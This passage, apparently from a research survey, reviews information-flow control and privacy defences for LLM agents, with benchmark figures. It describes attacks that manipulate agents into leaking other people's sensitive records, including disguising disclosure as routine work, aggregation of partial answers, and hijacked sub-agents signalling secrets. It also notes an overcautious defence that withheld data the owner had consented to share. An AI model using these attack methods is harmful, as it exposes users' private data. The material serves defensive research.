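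*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* disputes the usual way of measuring how much information-flow control reduces an agent's usefulness. Published comparisons count a task as failed if a label check blocks it, but they let the unprotected agent do anything. Real products ask a person for approval before consequential actions, so it would be fairer to count how often each agent has to ask. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced the number of requests by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Requests fell because the agent had to ask only when it could not show that an action was safe.

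Prudentia further reduces the number of approval requests by telling the planner about the labels and policies, so it can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer requests than Fides and completed up to 9% more tasks without human help. These counts assume that the user approves every request in a successful run, so they don't measure whether people would notice a malicious one. The approval experiments at Anthropic suggest that many would not.

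### Tracking influence through the model

Over-labelling would matter less if a tracker could work out which parts of the context had influenced a reply. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar reply, then regenerates the reply from those messages alone. The new reply needs only their labels, because the model did not receive the rest. A related system, RTBAS, estimates influence from the model's internal attention or by asking another model to judge. If the estimate is wrong, a secret could lose its label, so this approach blocks fewer actions but gives less certain protection.

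Influence tracking can also find flows that Fides misses. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, stresses that outside text can cause harm by influencing an agent, even if none of its content appears in the final action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that looks for this influence in the record of a finished run. It compares meanings instead of exact words, so it can recognise a secret that the model has paraphrased. If it finds no copied content, it replaces the suspicious source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If not, the source probably caused the action. NeuroTaint also stores labels with an agent's saved memories, so it can connect a document from Monday with a report the agent writes on Thursday.

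On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 and a version of Fides had 0.522. F1 accounts for both missed flows and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is designed to detect, which favours their system. Fides can block an action before it happens, while NeuroTaint examines the record afterwards, when the data may already have left.

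### Who supplies the labels

All of these guarantees depend on correct labels, and most data arrives without any. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attempt to add them to existing products. An experimental version of GitHub's tool server labels files and bug reports from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories "private" and "trusted". If an agent has read both an outsider's bug report and private code, a policy stops it from posting in public. That would block the GitHub attack on Willison's list.

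Such simple labels can be wrong. If a programmer copies a stranger's skill into a private repository, the skill becomes "trusted" even if nobody has reviewed it. Finer labels take more work. For each tool on a new server, Microsoft requires a policy, a description of the tool's output and a function that works out the labels.

A stranger's tool server is harder to guard against because the server's own replies carry the labels. A malicious server could mark its text as trusted, so the agent's owner needs a gateway or another component they control to assign the labels. Even correct labels on the tool results would not prevent an attack like the one on WhatsApp, because Fides and CaMeL both show tool descriptions directly to the planning model.

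## Who decides what may be disclosed when some data has to be shared?

An agent cannot book a medical appointment without telling the clinic who the patient is and when they are free. Noninterference would forbid this, because it requires that the clinic receive the same messages whatever the user's calendar contains. An agent that works with outsiders therefore needs declassification, a deliberate release of information derived from a secret. Someone has to decide which releases to allow, and an outsider who can influence that decision may learn more than the user intended.

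### What makes a release safe

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification* (2009), sort research on declassification by four questions: what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, and when. In the clinic example, an owner might let the booking component (where) send one free hour (what) on the user's authority (who) once the user has chosen that clinic (when). Sabelfeld and Sands also ask whether an attacker could compromise the release mechanism and extract more than intended.

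A remote author who writes the instructions is well placed to exploit a permitted release. Suppose the clinic's booking protocol needs one free hour. If trusted code always sends the earliest one, the clinic learns that hour and little else. If a routine written by the clinic chooses the hour, it can encode information about other calendar entries in that choice, as the weather routine could in its choice of city. Robust declassification, the principle that an attacker should not be able to use a permitted release to learn something else, rules out the second arrangement.

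Permission to tell one recipient also doesn't extend to the next, as with the nurse in Bijani's medical protocol. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with different arrangements of agents. In a seven-agent hierarchy, private data reached an agent beyond the original two in up to 52.2% of scenarios. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so the larger teams mainly changed who received the data.

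### Judging a flow by its setting

A label that lists permitted readers records who may have some data, but not for what purpose or in how much detail. *Contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting the information came from. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see.

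Norms can also require a vaguer answer. In an example from *ConVerse*, an assistant searching for a house for its user may say that the user needs room for visiting family, but not that Lisa's parents come every month from Vancouver. A rule that either shares or withholds the whole record cannot produce the vaguer answer.

A language model, a fixed rule or the user could apply these norms. A model can interpret a request that nobody foresaw, but it usually reads the outsider's arguments while deciding. An outsider cannot persuade a fixed rule, but somebody has to write the rule before the request arrives. Users know their own wishes best, but they can carefully review only a limited number of requests.

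### Leaving the decision to the model

Benchmarks suggest that models share too much even when nobody attacks them. *MAGPIE* (2025) put agents in a group chat and explicitly told them about penalties for disclosure. Depending on the model, the agents still revealed exact private values in 16% to 28.8% of cases without another agent asking for them.

Sharma and colleagues simulated 4,410 conversations between pairs of agents, each with its own user's memories. They measured how much necessary and how much inappropriate information the first agent shared. Qwen3-4B Instruct shared about 46% of what the task required and 4.7% of what it should have withheld. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were about 25% and 0.8%, respectively. None of the seven models tested shared a high proportion of the necessary information while leaking little. One possible reason is that some models say more overall, which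 would raise both figures. All seven were open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest current models.

Leakage is far higher when the other agent is hostile. On *ConVerse*'s travel tasks, privacy attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.6% of the time and against GPT-5 88.5% of the time. In the insurance and property tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away excessive detail in 91% to 94% of attacks on data that was useful for the task, and disclosed unrelated data in 58% to 72% of attacks. In these 2025 models, the data an agent had some reason to discuss was the hardest to protect.

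A written privacy procedure doesn't help if the model doesn't notice that the procedure applies. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that had to protect another person's sensitive records, such as a diagnosis, from an outsider who wanted them. The assistant's instructions came from SPR, an earlier project that used automated search to develop attacks and defences against each other. One version told the model to follow fixed steps when it received a request for information: check who was asking, ask the data owner for consent, and wait for a reply from the owner's own account. The model judged for itself whether each condition held.

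The earlier attacks, which relied on urgency, invented authority and faked consent, obtained 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items. Three new attacks by Shim and colleagues obtained 43.8% to 75.6%. This class of attack makes disclosure look like part of an ordinary task, so the model does not treat it as a request for information and never starts the procedure. It requires no prompt injection.

| Defence | Items leaked, earlier attacks | Items leaked, new attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
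|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, first version | 3.4–3.6% | 13.3–54.7% | 75.9% |
| SPR, second version (fixed steps) | 1.9–3.0% | 43.8–75.6% | 44.7% |
| SPR, third version | 1.2–1.7% | 39.7–69.7% | 60.7% |
| FlowSeal | 0–0.3% | 0.5–2.3% | 72.4% |

Each new version of SPR's instructions resisted the earlier attacks better than the previous version did, but the second and third versions leaked more than the first under every new attack. The more detailed instructions had improved the procedure but had not made the model better at recognising when to use it.

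### Moving the check outside the conversation

FlowSeal, the defence that Shim and colleagues propose, does not rely on the model to start the check. It labels sensitive records using ownership information that already exists, such as email senders and document permissions. Code then intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something and classifies the destination. It allows messages to trusted recipients, blocks those to recipients on a blacklist, and sends anything for an unknown recipient to a content check. In symbols, FlowSeal permits content c to go to destination d only if:

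level(c) ⊑ level(d), or declassify(c, d) = SAFE

FlowSeal classifies destinations and decides whether to run the check deterministically, so an outsider cannot persuade the agent to skip either step. Across all the attacks tested, including some adapted from other benchmarks, agents with FlowSeal leaked 0% to 3.3% of items. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the new attacks obtained 34.7% of items from an agent with a model-based defence and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

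The content check, *declassify*, is still a call to a language model, which receives only the protected records and the proposed message and returns one word. FlowSeal depends heavily on this judgement. When Shim and colleagues replaced the check with a rule that blocked everything for unknown recipients, agents completed none of the harmless tasks. When they let everything through, leakage under one new attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%.

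Hiding the conversation from the checker reduces the outsider's influence but doesn't remove it, because the outsider may have shaped the wording of the proposed message. Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection and malicious tools from their tests, so their results don't show what would happen if an outsider's tool server planted text aimed at the checker.

FlowSeal can also be too cautious. In another test, the data's owner was willing to consent and sharing was the correct outcome. The agent with FlowSeal disclosed only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the other defences tested, largely because it asked for consent less often.

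### Fixed formats and reduced data

Rules can control what agents say to each other as well as where their messages go. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) places two filters around a user's assistant, one for the other agent's messages and one for the user's data.

The first filter uses a language model to convert incoming free text into a fixed format, with fields such as the price per night or a hotel's star rating. Ordinary code then discards any field whose name or value is not on a permitted list. Hotel names cannot all be listed in advance, so the assistant sees placeholders such as "hotel_3" instead. An outsider might fool the model, but the code would still remove any field that is not on the list.

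The second filter removes detail from the user's data before it reaches the assistant. For example, it replaces a home address with "the Paris area", and a list of medications with a food allergy if the trip requires nothing more. A language model does this by following rules for the type of task. The model receives neither the other agent's messages nor the assistant's query, so the other agent cannot persuade it to release more detail.

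On *ConVerse*'s travel tasks, the two filters protected GPT-5 better together than separately:

| Protection | Successful privacy attacks | Required parts of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Reduced data only | 29.3% | 98.8% |
| Fixed format only | 20.7% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 95.6% |

Across all three types of task, the attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 10.2%. Reducing detail also worked much better than an all-or-nothing filter that passed any record relevant to the task. In a comparison on two of the travel users, attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against the all-or-nothing filter and 5.5% against the pair of firewalls. Most of the remaining leaks disclosed the right kind of information in too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" instead of "high-risk adventure activities".

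A model derived the rules from sample conversations that included some of the benchmark's own attacks, which favours the firewalls. But the rules also worked for users whose conversations had not contributed to them. For these users, 9.1% of attacks on GPT-5 succeeded, compared with 6.4% for the others. Abdelnabi and colleagues caution that sample conversations record what people did, which may differ from what they would approve of on reflection.

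Fixed formats suit travel bookings better than open-ended work. A stranger's new protocol document may need a field that the format does not include, and the firewall would discard that field until someone the user trusts added it to the format. Shim and colleagues report that their new attacks obtained 54.2% to 63.9% of items despite a firewall from this design. However, the researchers had switched off the filter that reduces the user's data, so the figures do not measure the full design.

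Rules can also depend on the recipient. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that alters a sensitive value only if the agent about to receive it lacks permission. The filter preserved 94.1% of authorised disclosures, compared with 20.5% for redacting every sensitive value. Unauthorised disclosure was 96.7% without a filter, 29.3% with theirs and 28.3% with full redaction. Nearly all of the remaining unauthorised disclosures involved values that the filter's detector had missed, so better rules about recipients would have helped little.

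### After a rule blocks a message

Even a good rule will sometimes block a message the user wants to send. Asking the user about every such case leads to approval fatigue. The user may also have no right to decide, as in Shim and colleagues' scenarios, where the records belong to somebody else.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, designed a system that offers the agent ways to continue after a block. Like Fides, APPA labels the agent's context with its permitted readers and level of trust, and reading can only make the label stricter. If the clinic is not among the permitted readers, the agent cannot fix this by reading more, and repeating the request will not help either. APPA instead searches the remedies that the owner has set up in advance:

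- *Meet a prerequisite.* The agent completes a missing step, such as logging a legal clearance before it sends contract terms.
- *Get a ruling on one call.* A person, a fixed rule or another model approves the exact message and recipient. The approval does not apply to any later call.
- *Transform the data.* A trusted program removes the sensitive parts, or assigns a label to data that arrived without one.
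- *Use a disposable branch.* A temporary copy of the agent reads the restricted data and returns only values in a format fixed beforehand, such as a number within set limits.

Suppose the agent must read a hospital letter to find out how long an appointment the user needs. A branch could read the letter, choose "30 minutes" from a short list of lengths, and return only that. If the owner has approved that kind of answer for release, the main agent can still write to the clinic. An agent that had read the whole letter would need a decision on whether its message could be sent, or a trusted program to remove private details from it.

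A fixed format limits how much a branch can reveal, but Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacked branch could still choose a false value or use a permitted one to signal a secret. Similarly, even an attacker who controls everything the model reads cannot obtain an exception beyond what the owner has authorised the approver to grant, but the approver can still rule wrongly within those limits.

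Before making a call, APPA also checks the label that the call would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. Checking only the current label would allow the email, because the agent has not yet read anything confidential.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office workflows. Agents using three models completed 88%, 89.5% and 90% of their 200 runs each, and no attack succeeded in the 600 runs. Similar agents without enforcement completed 90% to 92.5% of their runs, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5%. On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark by other developers, no attack succeeded against agents with APPA in 720 runs, but they completed only 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks. With a permissive version of the same setup, agents completed 82.5% to 95.8%.

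Kravchenko and colleagues tested what the remedies contributed by removing them one at a time on Bench-Corp, using GPT-5.6 Luna. Task completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches, and to 35% without the list of remedies. No attack succeeded in either case. Blocking was therefore enough to stop these attacks, while the remedies let the agent complete many more tasks.

In the same tests, the versions of Fides completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp runs and let some attacks through. These results are weak evidence about Fides itself, because the policies Kravchenko and colleagues wrote for it left out several restrictions that Bench-Corp tests.

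### Permitted answers that add up

A recipient can combine many answers that were each harmless enough to permit. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases (2²⁰), which could be enough to single out one person in a large city. Giving less detail slows this but doesn't stop it. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that region, family structure, allergies and budget might together identify a user, even if each is vague. They also note that their firewall does not formally account for such combinations.

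In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 scenarios in which each of several agents held one piece of the information needed for an inference. In their example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has a record of what each customer bought, and a third has insurance claims. Together, the agents' answers suggest that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

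With two of the three models tested, agents that reasoned about each question on its own blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive ones. Asking each agent to work out what the questioner might be trying to learn raised this to between 89% and 97%, but success on harmless tasks fell to between 53% and 62%. A third method let the agents share their question-and-answer histories and let any one of them veto a reply. It blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive questions and kept success on harmless tasks at 66% to 70%.

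In 179,098 checks of their own agents' runs, Ogundoyin and Ikram confirmed no case in which someone could reconstruct a withheld fact from messages that did not disclose it. This is compatible with the results of Patil and colleagues, who made sure that the pieces fitted together and gave the attacker a correct plan for collecting them, so their figures are close to an upper bound. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested whether such pieces turned up in scenarios that nobody had designed to contain them. The risk from a determined questioner falls somewhere in between. In *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), an automated adversary that adapted its questions during a conversation succeeded up to 75% of the time, often through a series of partial disclosures.

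Direct disclosures also accumulate as a conversation continues. Sharma and colleagues found up to three times as much leakage after six turns as after one. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's longer runs, 62% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, so limiting conversation length would often come too late to prevent them. The type of question mattered more than the length. Agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of turns that asked them to confirm something, and in no more than 2.7% of turns with any other type of question.

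A shared history helps only if the agents can tell which questions come from the same party. On an open network, one outsider can ask under several names, and several outsiders can pool the answers they receive. The history also needs protection, because it brings together information the agents had kept apart.
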